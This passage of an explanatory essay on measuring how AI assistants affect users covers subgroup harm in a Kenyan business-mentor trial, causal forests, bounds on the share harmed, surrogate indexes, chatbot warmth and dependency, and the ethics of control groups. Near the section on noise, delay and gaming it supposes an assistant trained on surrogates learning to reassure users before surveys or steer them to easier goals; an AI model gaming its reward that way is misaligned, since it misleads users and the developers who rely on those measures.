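The loss and the gain average out to the +0.05 in the top row. Evaluators who looked only at that average would have concluded that the mentor made little difference to anyone.

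The evidence that the mentor harmed weaker businesses is firmer than the evidence that it helped stronger ones. In the journal version's online appendix, Otis and colleagues report p-values, corrected for multiple tests, of .02 for the loss, .09 for the gain and .02 for the difference between the two halves. They report no significant difference by gender or earlier ChatGPT use, the other two characteristics in the registered plan.

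Stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions and received similar advice. In the 2024 version, a model trained on the text of owners' questions could not predict which half they belonged to. Otis and colleagues think the results differed because the two groups chose to follow different suggestions. Stronger owners described changes specific to their business, such as renting out gaming accessories in an internet café. Weaker owners turned more often to discounts and advertising, which can reduce profit if they don't bring in enough customers.

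The appendix supports only part of this explanation. Among weaker owners, the mentor raised the share who mentioned discounts or advertising from 41% to about 53%. But 55% of stronger owners in the control group mentioned them too, so these methods can't be a mistake for everyone. They may suit an established shop better than a struggling one. The researchers randomized access to the mentor but not which advice owners followed, and they call this part of their analysis exploratory.

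The results are the reverse of those in the customer-support study, where the least skilled workers gained most. Otis and colleagues point out that earlier experiments gave people narrow tasks, in which they could often use the AI's suggestions unchanged. The Kenyan owners received an average of about 24 suggestions each and had to work out which suited their business. This may well explain the contrast, though the studies also differed in country, occupation and version of the technology.

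The losses occurred even though the researchers had warned owners that the mentor could give wrong or unhelpful advice. In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East), the researchers suggest setting tighter guardrails for weaker performers and giving the AI more information about each business, but they did not test either idea in the trial.

It is unclear how many owners already had access to similar advice. The magazine article says 80% of owners had never used ChatGPT or any other generative AI tool, but the appendix says 36% used ChatGPT at least once a week. If the appendix is right, some of the control group were probably also getting advice from AI, and the trial may have understated both the gain and the loss.

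### How causal forests look for differences

A registered plan can cover only the differences that researchers think of in advance. Causal forests, which Wager and Athey developed, search for others. A forest is a collection of causal trees. To grow a tree, an algorithm takes the people in a trial and tries many ways of dividing them in two, such as by age or income. It estimates the assistant's effect on each side and scores the split. Hou and Fernández-Loría give a simple scoring rule:

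score = [n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)²] × (τ̂₁ − τ̂₂)²

n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people on the two sides, and τ̂₁ and τ̂₂ are the estimated effects. A split scores higher when the effects on its two sides differ more, whatever the outcomes. If people with savings find jobs more often, but the assistant raises the job-finding rate by 7 points with or without savings, splitting by savings scores zero. Splitting the 1,000 people in the example by whether they are struggling gives two equal groups whose effects differ by 5 points, so it scores 0.25 × 5² = 6.25. A split between 100 people and the other 900 with the same 5-point difference scores only 0.09 × 5² = 2.25, because the groups are uneven.

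The algorithm keeps the best split and repeats the search on each side until the groups are small. Ana's estimated effect is the difference in outcomes between people in her group with and without the assistant. One tree can depend heavily on a few participants, so a forest averages the estimates from many trees, each grown from a different random part of the data.

This search exaggerates differences if the algorithm uses the same people to choose the splits and to estimate the effects. Suppose an assistant adds 7.5 points for everybody, and the algorithm can divide 1,000 people in half by any of 20 unrelated characteristics. Chance will typically make the largest of the 20 differences in estimated gain between halves about 13 points. The tree would show a gain of 14 points for one half and 1 point for the other, and a company might wrongly withdraw the assistant from the second half.

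Honest estimation avoids this by using one part of the data to choose the splits and another to estimate the effects. If a split reflects only chance in the first part, the second part will show no difference on average. Wager and Athey's method divides the data again for each tree, so everyone's data are used to choose splits in some trees and to estimate effects in others.

Honest estimation leaves each tree with less data for finding real differences. In tests on 7,500 benchmark datasets, Hou and Fernández-Loría found that honest forests could need up to 27% more data to match the accuracy of forests that reuse their data. Honest estimation worked reasonably well when differences were small or hard to detect. This is probably the case in most trials of assistants and well-being, so honest estimation seems a sensible default for them.

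In the 2024 version of their paper, Otis and colleagues used a related machine-learning method to sort the Kenyan owners by their predicted effect. The half with lower predictions lost 0.27 standard deviations on average, and the other half gained 0.35. The share of stronger businesses was 34 percentage points higher in the half that gained. This supports the registered result, though both analyses use the same 640 people, so the same chance errors could affect both.

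### How many people are worse off

Even a detailed set of conditional averages doesn't show how many people an assistant harmed. Suppose a huge, flawless trial finds that 60% of people with the assistant reach their goal, compared with 50% without it. Everyone belongs to one of four types, and very different mixtures of the types produce exactly these results:

| Type | Nobody harmed | Outcomes with and without are unrelated | As many as possible harmed |
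|---|---|---|---|
| Helped: succeeds only with the assistant | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Harmed: succeeds only without it | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Succeeds either way | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Fails either way | 40% | 20% | 0% |

If 50% of people succeed without the assistant and 60% succeed with it, the share harmed can be anywhere from 0% to 40%. A harmed person would succeed without the assistant but fail with it, and only 40% of people fail with it, so at most 40% can be harmed. People who succeed either way count in both success rates, so the 10-point increase is the share helped minus the share harmed. That difference is possible even if nobody is harmed. If the assistant had instead lowered success from 60% to 50%, at least 10% would have to be harmed.

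Write P₁ for the success rate with the assistant and P₀ for the rate without it:

max(0, P₀ − P₁) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(P₀, 1 − P₁)

*Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) credits Gadbury and colleagues with these bounds. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) proves that more data from such a trial cannot narrow the bounds without further information about the participants. He concludes that a change with no average effect "cannot in earnest be called 'harmless.'"

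Researchers can narrow the range by using information collected before the trial to calculate the bounds for each group of people, then averaging them. In the first section's example, success rises from 50% to 57.5% over all 1,000 people, so up to 42.5% could be harmed. The limit is 30% among struggling people, whose success rises from 30% to 40%, and 25% among the others, whose success rises from 70% to 75%. The combined limit is 27.5%.

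Comparing subgroups can also prove that an assistant harmed some people, even when its average effect is zero. Suppose it raised the success rate from 30% to 40% among struggling people but lowered it from 70% to 60% among the others, and the two groups were the same size. At least 10% of the others, or 5% of everyone, would have been harmed, and the share of everyone harmed could be as high as 35%.

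Here, a user is "harmed" if their outcome is worse than it would have been without the assistant. If Ana spends an extra day polishing a job application with an assistant, she might miss out on the job because she applied late. Another user might get a job because he applied a day later. Almost any change in people's routines will help some and harm others in this way, so finding that some users were harmed doesn't show that the assistant gave bad advice.

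### Rare and severe harm

An assistant may also seriously harm a few people, for example by encouraging a delusion or a suicide attempt. Such harm can be entirely invisible in an average, as the example of GPT-4o's last users showed. Researchers have to count severe events directly, and most trials are too small to include any.

A count of zero provides little reassurance, as the rule of three shows. If an event happens to a share p of people, the chance of seeing none among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of seeing none, we solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

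| People followed, with no events | Highest rate still plausible | Possible cases per million users |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The rule of three works only if researchers know what happened to everyone. In the ChatGPT trial, 263 of the 306 people in the two-week group finished. If none of the 263 came to serious harm from stopping their use of ChatGPT, the rate of harm could still be as high as 1.1%. The other 43 might also include someone who dropped out because of a crisis.

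The rule also applies only to people like those in the trial. Mental-health trials often exclude people who are suicidal or psychotic for safety reasons, and people in crisis are less likely to volunteer for any study. Public chatbots don't screen out these users. A trial of 30,000 stable volunteers could therefore find no severe harm from a product that is dangerous for the people the trial excluded.

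If severe events occur, researchers need a comparison group, because some would have happened without the assistant. To reliably detect a doubling in severe events from one to two people per 1,000, a trial needs about 23,500 people per group. A large developer could run a holdout of that size and, with participants' consent, use hospital records to count events. Smaller teams could combine their trials if they defined and recorded severe events in the same way.

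A case-control study needs far fewer people because it starts with those who have had the event. Researchers might compare earlier chatbot use among people admitted to hospital with a first episode of psychosis and similar people who weren't admitted. If 20% of the patients and 10% of the others had been heavy users, about 200 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference. But someone in the early stages of psychosis may stay up all night talking to a chatbot because of the illness, which is confounding by indication again. Dated chat logs would help doctors check whether the first signs of illness appeared before or after the heavy use began.

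Individual reports from users, families and doctors can reveal a danger sooner than any of these studies, though they can't show how common it is. A detailed log can show that a chatbot encouraged a particular delusion or gave dangerous instructions, and a developer can fix that fault without waiting for an estimate of how many people it harmed.

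## From short trials to lasting outcomes and training signals

A trial large enough to count rare harms may still be far too short. Most of the trials described so far lasted between 20 minutes and six months, but people may need years to find out whether a career change was wise. Assistants don't stay in service that long. A five-year follow-up of the AI Security Institute's 2025 trial of personal advice would report on GPT-4o about four years after OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT.

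Online platforms have had this problem for longer. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop of 26 specialists from 15 platforms and four universities. Platforms typically run an experiment for three days to three months, then extrapolate to the outcomes they care about over quarters or years. Participants said short-run and long-run effects usually have the same sign. In 200 Netflix experiments, the launch decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time.

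The exceptions often involve the quality of content. Facebook once removed some quality signals from its ranking of posts for a random group of users. Those users were more active than others after a month, but less active after two years. A change that makes an assistant more flattering could plausibly follow a similar pattern. The platforms' record is also only partly reassuring because it covers activity and revenue, and someone can use an app more while their life gets worse.

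### The surrogate index

A surrogate outcome is an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome nobody has observed yet. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several such measurements into a prediction. Suppose a job center gives an assistant to a random half of its job-seekers and wants to know after three months how many more of them will be in work after two years:

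1. In older records, fit an equation that predicts employment at two years from early measures, such as having a job or being on a training course at three months, and from background variables such as age.
2. Use the equation to calculate a predicted chance of employment for everyone in the trial.
3. Subtract the average prediction in the group without the assistant from the average in the group with it.

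If S stands for the early measures, X for background variables and Y for the late outcome, the surrogate index is the prediction from the older records:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

Estimated long-term effect = E[μ(S, X) | assistant] − E[μ(S, X) | no assistant]

Suppose the older records show that people with a job at three months were 20 percentage points more likely to be in work at two years, and people on a course were 10 points more likely. If the assistant raises early employment by 6 points and course enrollment by 4, the predicted effect on employment at two years is 0.06 × 20 + 0.04 × 10 = 1.6 points.

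Besides random assignment, the method needs two assumptions. The first, surrogacy, is that once we know someone's early measures and background, knowing whether they had the assistant doesn't improve our prediction of the late outcome. This fails if the assistant teaches Ana interview skills that don't help her until next year. The second, comparability, is that early measures predict the late outcome equally well in the older records and in the trial. Records from before ChatGPT might not meet it.

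Hidden confounders can also bias the index. Conscientious people may find work sooner and keep it longer, so part of the 20 points may reflect conscientiousness. An assistant that writes Ana's applications may get her a job sooner without making her more conscientious, and the index would then overstate the assistant's lasting effect. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a variant for cases with unobserved confounding. Athey and colleagues point out that researchers can't detect a failure of surrogacy from the usual data, because the older records don't show who had the treatment and the trial doesn't yet show the late outcome.

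Athey and colleagues tested the index on a Californian job program from the 1980s. Researchers had followed its participants for nine years. The trial in Riverside had randomly assigned 4,405 welfare recipients to the program and 1,040 to a control group. Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's long-term results and tried to predict them using records of 13,725 people at three other sites. The program's actual effect on employment, averaged over the nine years, was 6.4 percentage points.

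| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The program's effect was large at first and then faded, so extrapolating from the first 18 months would have given almost twice the true effect. The index came close because early jobs at the other sites had only partially predicted later employment.

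The result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy to pass. The nine-year average includes the first six quarters, so a sixth of the outcome was already known. The 95% interval for the true effect runs from about 4 to 9 points, so a noticeably worse prediction would also have looked acceptable. In another test, *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that an index gave estimates after the first month that were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue.

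An index can also look more precise than it is. At six quarters, its standard error was 0.6 points, compared with 1.2 for the estimate from the full nine years. Some of the added precision is real, because the index ignores changes in people's later lives that have nothing to do with the program. But Sigerson and colleagues warn that confidence intervals based on such standard errors don't account for the risk that the assumptions are wrong.

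For assistants, the main obstacle is a lack of long-term data on earlier users. Researchers would have to follow many users for years, recording goals, regret and well-being, before they could estimate which early measures predict these outcomes.

### Warm chatbots and temporary mood gains

Users' mood just after a chat is an obvious candidate for a surrogate because it is easy to measure. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested how a chatbot's warmth affects mood and longer-term well-being. They recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to a version of Meta's Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

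The researchers varied the model's warmth with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its replies in a chosen direction. They had trained the vector on pairs of replies, one seeking a relationship with the user and the other avoiding it. Multiplying the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 gave five doses, from cold and formal to very friendly. Written instructions would have been less reliable because users can override them. In simulated tests, requests to change style shifted models given written instructions by around 4 points on a ten-point scale, but shifted steered models by less than 0.25.

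Participants were randomly assigned a dose, a type of topic (personal problems or UK policy), and a model with or without memory of earlier chats. Mood after each conversation was 2.5 points higher on a 100-point scale with warm models than with cold ones (95% interval 1.4 to 3.7). It declined by 0.12 points per session with warm models and 0.04 with cold ones, which would shrink the advantage from roughly 3.3 points to 1.8 over 20 sessions. The warm models' advantage in ratings of how engaging they were shrank more clearly, from 11 points to 4.

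After four weeks, warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health, which combined measures of depression, anxiety and well-being (0.00 standard deviations, −0.05 to +0.05). It also had no detectable effect on social health, which covered loneliness and social contact (+0.04, −0.02 to +0.10).

This result rules out a large benefit from warmth, but it doesn't show that mood is a useless surrogate. Suppose mood ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, and people one standard deviation happier after chats score half a standard deviation higher on emotional health. An index based on mood would then predict an emotional health gain of 2.5 / 20 × 0.5 = 0.06 standard deviations, barely outside the trial's interval. A slightly weaker link between mood and health would put the prediction inside the interval.

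The comparison between conversation topics is a better example of a misleading early measure. In the first session, people who discussed personal problems liked the model 3.9 points more than people who discussed policy, and found it more engaging. Four weeks later, their emotional health was 0.06 standard deviations worse (p = .033). A developer that relied on first impressions would have picked the topic with the worse emotional outcome, though the difference was small.

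Warm models also increased people's sadness when the week's conversations ended and their self-rated likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future, both by 6 points. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing signals of dependency because their sadness at stopping rose over the month while their liking for the model fell. They estimate one additional case for every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one. That estimate is tentative because it comes from a one-sided test (p = .025) and sadness rose mainly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access.

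Kirk and colleagues report in their abstract that four weeks of AI use gave no discernible benefit to psychosocial health, but their main trial had no group without a chatbot. They also compared its participants with 1,506 people who had a single conversation in a separate trial. Those who had discussed policy for a month had better emotional health than the single-conversation group. The researchers hadn't randomized people between the two trials, so this is weak evidence of a benefit, but it doesn't fit the abstract's general statement.

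### Five days of personalized advice

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), all at Google DeepMind, found another early difference that shrank. They analyzed data from 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They randomly assigned participants to a model with memory of earlier sessions, one with their answers to a long questionnaire, or one with no personal information.

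After the first session, people with either personalized model were less inclined to take its advice than the control group, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. In a one-day trial, this would have looked like an effect of personalization. By the fifth day, the estimated gap had roughly halved for the questionnaire version. The memory version had no earlier sessions to draw on during the first day, so its early gap probably came from other differences in its instructions.

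Closeness to the chatbot and its perceived usefulness rose over the week in all three groups. Akbulut and colleagues attribute these changes to repeated exposure. But the study had no group that answered the same daily questions without a chatbot, so we can't separate the effect of exposure from that of growing familiarity with the study.

Neither kind of personalization detectably changed regret about sharing information or about decisions during the study. For the questionnaire version, the interval was about −0.03 to +0.3 standard deviations, so a modest increase in regret remains possible. Participants also answered the regret questions at the end of the fifth session, before most could have seen how the advice turned out.

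### Randomizing moments instead of people

A micro-randomized trial assigns each person at random many times. Each time a user asks for help, the software might choose at random between answering and asking a question first. Researchers then compare what happens shortly after each kind of reply, averaging over whatever replies came earlier. Statisticians call this average difference a causal excursion effect. Because each person contributes many comparisons, a small group can be enough.

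Louie, Converse and colleagues (2026), in *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, used this design with 25 psychotherapy students over five weeks. Students practiced by talking to simulated patients. After each session, the software randomly chose one of four review activities, and students rated how much they had learned on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Review activity | Rating compared with baseline | 95% interval |
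|---|---|---|
| Reflect on the whole session, no AI feedback | Baseline (4.61) | |
| Reflect on individual replies, no AI feedback | −0.55 | −2.18 to +1.08 |
| Reflect on the whole session, with AI feedback | +0.05 | −0.91 to +1.02 |
| Reflect on individual replies, with AI feedback | +1.29 | +0.29 to +2.29 |

Students thought they learned most from the last activity, but an automated measure of how well they asked questions fell in their next practice session. The researchers tested four skills for each of the three activities, so the fall could be due to chance. The ratings are also weak evidence, because students rated only 91 of 171 sessions and a software fault that hid some of the baseline activity's prompts affected 48% of decision points. Still, the trial shows why researchers should check whether perceived learning matches measured skill before using it as a substitute.

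Randomizing each reply separately is much less useful for measuring lasting outcomes, because everyone ends up with a similar mixture of treatments. If software flips a coin at 100 moments for each person, about 95% of people will get the question-first reply between 40 and 60 times. Comparing these people a year later gives little evidence of what would have happened with 100 such replies or none. Even if every reply had the same small effect, estimating the total effect this way would take about 100 times as many people as a trial that gave half its participants question-first replies every time and the other half none.

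Lingering effects can also shrink the measured difference between asking a question and giving a plain answer. If one good question helps Ana think more clearly for a month, she will also do better after the plain answers that follow.

### From a trial to a reward

Developers often train assistants on people's ratings of single replies. Raters compare two answers, and developers use their choices to train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Kirk and colleagues argue that such ratings overstate people's lasting approval of warm models, because raters judge replies at the moment when warmth is most appealing.

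Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that developers offer an optional mode trained for long-term well-being, using signals such as later regret and progress toward goals. They write that existing approaches to alignment don't train for long-term well-being, so the mode is still only a proposal. Part of their case rests on the GPT-4o trial's broad claim that AI advice doesn't improve well-being, but the trial's design couldn't support that claim.

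To make the proposal causal, researchers would randomly assign consenting users to one of two model versions. Months later, they would ask everyone, including people who had stopped using the assistant, about the goals and decisions each person had named at the start. The developer could then keep the version whose assigned users made more progress or had fewer regrets.

The same estimates could help calibrate a reward model. Suppose a developer scores replies for helpfulness and warmth and runs two long trials, each comparing a new version with the old one:

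| Trial | Change in helpfulness | Change in warmth | Effect on later goal progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.04 |
| 2 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.02 |

Each point of helpfulness is worth 0.04 / 0.5 = +0.08 and each point of warmth −0.04. The new reward would add points for helpfulness and subtract half as many for warmth. This reward is a surrogate index, and it assumes that the versions affect goals only through these two scores. It also assumes that every point of warmth has the same effect, but participants in Kirk's trial liked moderately warm models best. Estimating the weights for a reward with ten components would require at least ten long trials.

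### Why a good outcome doesn't prove a good conversation

It may seem simpler to reward each conversation according to how the user's life went afterwards. Anderson and colleagues suggest something close to this when they describe training on comparisons between conversations that end in lower regret and those that end in more. Without randomization, such comparisons bring back selection bias. Suppose an assistant suggests either an ambitious plan or a small first step to 1,000 people, half of whom are struggling:

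| Group | Succeed after a plan | Succeed after a small step | Share given a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Struggling (500) | 35% | 40% | 20% |
| Others (500) | 70% | 75% | 80% |

For everyone, the chance of success is 5 percentage points higher with a small step than with an ambitious plan. But most plans go to people who are already doing well, so 63% of people given a plan succeed, compared with 47% of people given a small step. Training on these outcomes would push the assistant toward giving everyone ambitious plans.

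It could also reward the assistant for losing the people who most need help. In the first section's example, 400 of the 500 users were struggling, and 47% of all users reached their goal. If half of the struggling users had found the assistant unpleasant and left, 52% of those who stayed would have reached their goal, even though nobody had received better help. An intention-to-treat comparison avoids this error by counting the people who left.

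Randomizing replies among people in the same situation removes the selection bias, but a single reply rarely affects someone's life much. If it changes later well-being by 0.001 standard deviations, detecting the effect takes about 16 million people per group. Comparing whole versions of the assistant is more realistic because their small differences add up over months. Detecting a difference of 0.02 standard deviations between versions would take about 40,000 people per group, or 80,000 if only half answer the final survey.

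### Noise, delay and gaming

Choosing the best of several versions exaggerates its advantage. If ten equally good versions each have 1,600 users, chance will typically put the winner about 0.04 standard deviations above the average. A developer should therefore test the winner again on new users before adjusting a reward model to match it.

Noise also makes early measures look more useful than they are. By chance, one version of the assistant may be assigned users who were already more contented, and who then report both a better mood in week one and less regret in month six. Across many past trials, this alone creates a correlation between early and late differences, even if no version had any effect. Sigerson and colleagues describe a remedy, which is to split each trial's users at random into two halves, then estimate the early effect from one half and the late effect from the other.

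Delay is harder to fix because by the time a six-month trial ends, the developer may have replaced both versions it compared. The developer can still apply the results to a new model if they concern something the new model shares, such as how often it disagrees with users. But Sigerson and colleagues report that surrogates tend to work only among experiments of the same kind and become outdated as products change.

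Training on a surrogate can also destroy the relationship that made it useful. In one example from the workshop, a company finds that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, so it sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60 as it did before. An assistant trained to reduce reported regret might similarly learn to tell people, just before the survey, that they chose well, and one trained on goal progress might steer them toward easier goals.

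Using several early measures makes this harder. Athey and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which raises clicks on an advertisement but not the time people spend on the seller's website. Developers could also keep some outcomes out of training, such as employment records that users agree to share, and check whether these improve along with the reward. They would still need some long trials, because a surrogate may stop predicting lasting outcomes once a model has trained on it.

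## The ethics of withholding assistance

The long trials in the previous section would leave some people without an assistant, or with an older version, for months. Researchers wrong those people if they already know that the assistant helps. If they don't know, a company that gives the assistant to everyone is also experimenting on its users, but without a control group that could reveal harm.

In the first section's example, the assistant would raise the share of people who reach their goals by 7.5 percentage points if everyone used it. Withholding it from 500 people would mean about 38 fewer successes. If it instead lowered the share by 7.5 points, launching it to a million people without a trial would mean 75,000 fewer successes. These numbers favor running a trial, but they don't make it fair to the 500 people. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), the best-known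 international statement of ethics for medical research, states that the search for knowledge can never take precedence over participants' rights and interests.

A launch also differs from an experiment because people choose for themselves whether to use the assistant. They may choose badly if nobody knows how it affects them, but a holdout takes the choice away, which is why participants' consent matters so much.

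### Equipoise

Equipoise is real uncertainty about which arm of a trial is better for participants. *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (Freedman, 1987) distinguishes two versions. Theoretical equipoise requires the evidence for each arm to be exactly balanced. A hunch or the first few results can upset that balance, so this version would rule out almost every trial. Clinical equipoise requires only that experts disagree, or soon will, about which arm is preferable. A researcher who favors one arm can still run the trial if she accepts that competent colleagues favor the other, although she may have to tell participants about a strong preference.

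Freedman added that a trial must be likely to settle the disagreement, which makes sample size an ethical matter. If a trial is too small to detect the effect that experts disagree about, participants go without the assistant and researchers learn little. Researchers can learn just as little from a trial with unrealistic conditions, such as one that blocks every rival AI tool for six months.

Some critics reject equipoise because it treats researchers as if they were participants' doctors. This criticism partly applies to studies of AI assistants, since ChatGPT is not a prescribed treatment and a researcher who studies someone's job search has no duty to find that person the best available help. But the researcher must still be honest with participants about what is known and protect them from serious harm.

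### Helping with work, perhaps harming friendships

Experts might agree that an assistant speeds up Ana's work but disagree about whether it makes her lonelier. There would then be equipoise about loneliness but not about work. Freedman noted that most medical choices also involve several effects, and that balancing them exactly would require "a rigorous calculus of apples and oranges." For him, equipoise depends on whether experts disagree about which option is preferable overall. That disagreement seems real for assistants and well-being, given that personal advice from GPT-4o had no detectable lasting advantage over a chat about hobbies.

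A trial can therefore satisfy clinical equipoise even though Ana will almost certainly write her reports more slowly during it. The delay would matter more to a freelancer with a deadline than to someone who has retired. Freedman rejected another philosopher's proposal that a patient's own values could restore equipoise, because he thought a doctor shouldn't offer a treatment he considers inferior, even to a patient who would accept it. This objection is weaker for assistants, because no profession has the expertise to decide how many hours of work an evening with friends is worth. Researchers can tell Ana how much more slowly she is likely to work and let her decide whether to take part.

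Researchers could let a participant keep the assistant for work and ask her to give up only personal conversations with it. This would reduce the burden on her, but the study couldn't test whether practical help from AI displaces small exchanges with other people, as Zhao and colleagues suspected after studying a break from ChatGPT.

### What the Declaration of Helsinki allows

Under the 2024 revision of the Declaration of Helsinki, researchers must normally test a new intervention against the best proven one. They may use a placebo or no intervention if nothing proven exists. They may also do so for compelling methodological reasons, but only if going without the proven intervention adds no risk of serious or irreversible harm.

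Nothing is clearly proven to help people choose a career, so an untreated control group would be acceptable in a trial of career advice. Effective treatments for depression do exist, so a company testing a chatbot for depression has to offer the control group a proven treatment or meet the second exception, even though the chatbot itself is unproven. Some readings are stricter. According to *Duty and healing*, Freedman's concept of equipoise rules out placebos whenever a proven treatment exists. *Placebo Effects in Psychotherapy* describes a reading on which an untreated group is acceptable only when the illness is minor and no effective therapy is available.

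The Declaration of Helsinki isn't itself a law. It covers medical research, which clearly includes a trial about depression. It probably doesn't cover a trial about job-hunting, but its rules on consent and stopping a trial are still a sensible guide there.

### The Therabot trial and the problem with waitlists

A waitlist can make a trial fairer to its control group. Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College used one to test Therabot, a therapy chatbot, in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025). They recruited 210 US adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 people to the chatbot and 104 to a waitlist, according to The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could use it without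 prompts for another four.

| Average change in depression score (scale 0–27) | Therabot | Waitlist | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 4 weeks | −6.1 | −2.6 | −3.5 |
| After 8 weeks | −7.9 | −4.2 | −3.7 |

Anxiety and concerns about weight also improved more with Therabot than on the waitlist, by about 0.8 standard deviations after four weeks. Heinz and colleagues note that a fall of five points or more in a person's depression score is clinically meaningful. The average Therabot user's score fell by more than five points, but the average fall on the waitlist, without the chatbot, was over 40% as large at four weeks.

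A waitlist accounts for natural recovery and regression to the mean, but waiting may slow recovery. *Methods for pragmatic randomized clinical trials of pain therapies* warns that symptoms may persist while people anticipate treatment. *Effects of a waiting list control design on alcohol consumption* mentions a trial in which some smokers disliked having to wait and decided to quit later. Someone who expects to get Therabot in two months might similarly put off looking for a therapist.

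*The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* cites an analysis of many depression trials in which people on waitlists did worse than people in usual care by 0.29 standard deviations (95% interval 0.14 to 0.45), which made therapy look better against a waitlist. In the Therabot trial, 0.29 standard deviations would be about 1.8 points, half of the chatbot's advantage at four weeks. This is only a rough guide, because usual care often includes real treatment, and part of the 0.29 may be a benefit of that care rather than a harm of waiting. About 27% of the people in the Therabot trial were also receiving other treatment.

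Improvement on a waitlist doesn't rule out this bias. *Two in one*, a trial of an online program for chronic pain and depression, argues that its waitlist probably didn't inflate the results because people on it improved too, but they might have improved more if nobody had told them to wait. Researchers could test this with the design used in *Exploratory randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of a waiting list control* (Cunningham, Kypri and McCambridge, 2013), which gave 185 problem drinkers the same kind of personalized feedback but told a randomly chosen group that they were on a waiting list. Any systematic difference between the groups must come from what people were told.

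The waitlist was probably ethically defensible because it was short and nobody had to give up existing care. The difference in safety monitoring is more worrying. Staff checked all of Therabot's replies after it sent them, stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and corrected 13 inappropriate replies. Waitlisted participants filled in questionnaires every four weeks, according to the trial's registration, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating Disorders*. Staff therefore had far fewer chances to notice if someone on the waitlist was in danger.

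### Delaying a new tool

Delaying assistance is easiest to justify when supply is limited. If a job center has only two trainers, somebody has to wait, and a lottery is at least as fair as serving people in order of arrival. A stepped-wedge rollout can use that lottery as a trial. A company that could give everyone access today but holds it back has created the shortage itself and needs a better reason for the delay.

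Participants should know before assignment how long they might wait and that they can leave or look for other help. Researchers should exclude people who need help urgently and ask both groups about serious problems equally often.

Trials that withhold an assistant also need a rule for stopping early. Freedman would end a trial once no open-minded expert who had seen the results could still favor the arm that is doing worse. To judge this, someone, usually an independent committee, has to look at the results during the trial. But if an assistant has no effect and the committee tests for one five times at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%. Committees therefore often require much stronger evidence before stopping for benefit, such as a p-value below .001, though they can reasonably act on weaker evidence of serious harm.

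Before a medical trial starts, its sponsors must plan how participants who still need the intervention will get it afterwards if it proves beneficial and reasonably safe. This is harder with assistants than with drugs, because the developer may have retired the model by then. Researchers also shouldn't promise the assistant unconditionally to people on a waitlist, because if the trial finds that it does harm, keeping the promise would expose the control group to that harm.

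Other designs deny people less, but each has a drawback:

| Design | What the comparison group gets | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed access | The assistant, later | Waiting may inflate the benefit |
| Active control | Another tool or activity | Can hide a benefit that both provide |
| Encouragement | The same access, without the reminder | Measures effects only on compliers and needs far more people |

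*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* describes a trial with an active control. For two weeks, 81 people used a version of the therapy chatbot Woebot with generative AI, and 79 used a version that followed fixed rules. The trial was double-blind, which reduces demand effects, and everyone got a chatbot, but it couldn't show whether either version was better than no chatbot. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, included that comparison by assigning 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or questionnaires alone, though the study gave the questionnaire-only group no chatbot.

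A company that wants to report a large benefit has a reason to avoid active controls. *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants* summarizes an earlier review, which found that psychological treatments for depression showed the smallest benefits when compared with active controls.

Encouraging people to use an assistant can also do harm. In the Stanford coding course, offering students GPT-4 appears to have discouraged some of them from taking the exam. Researchers should monitor the people they encourage as well as those they don't.

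### Paying dependent users to stop

Undue inducement is an offer so attractive that people accept a risk they would otherwise have good reason to refuse. The usual worry is that someone short of money will agree to give up an assistant she badly needs. Participants deserve some payment for their time and inconvenience, but an ethics committee should reject an unreasonable risk whatever the payment. The $40 a week in the ChatGPT trial probably wasn't an undue inducement for most people, because nearly two-thirds of the users screened weren't willing to stop using ChatGPT for that amount, but it might still have been hard to refuse for somebody behind on the rent.

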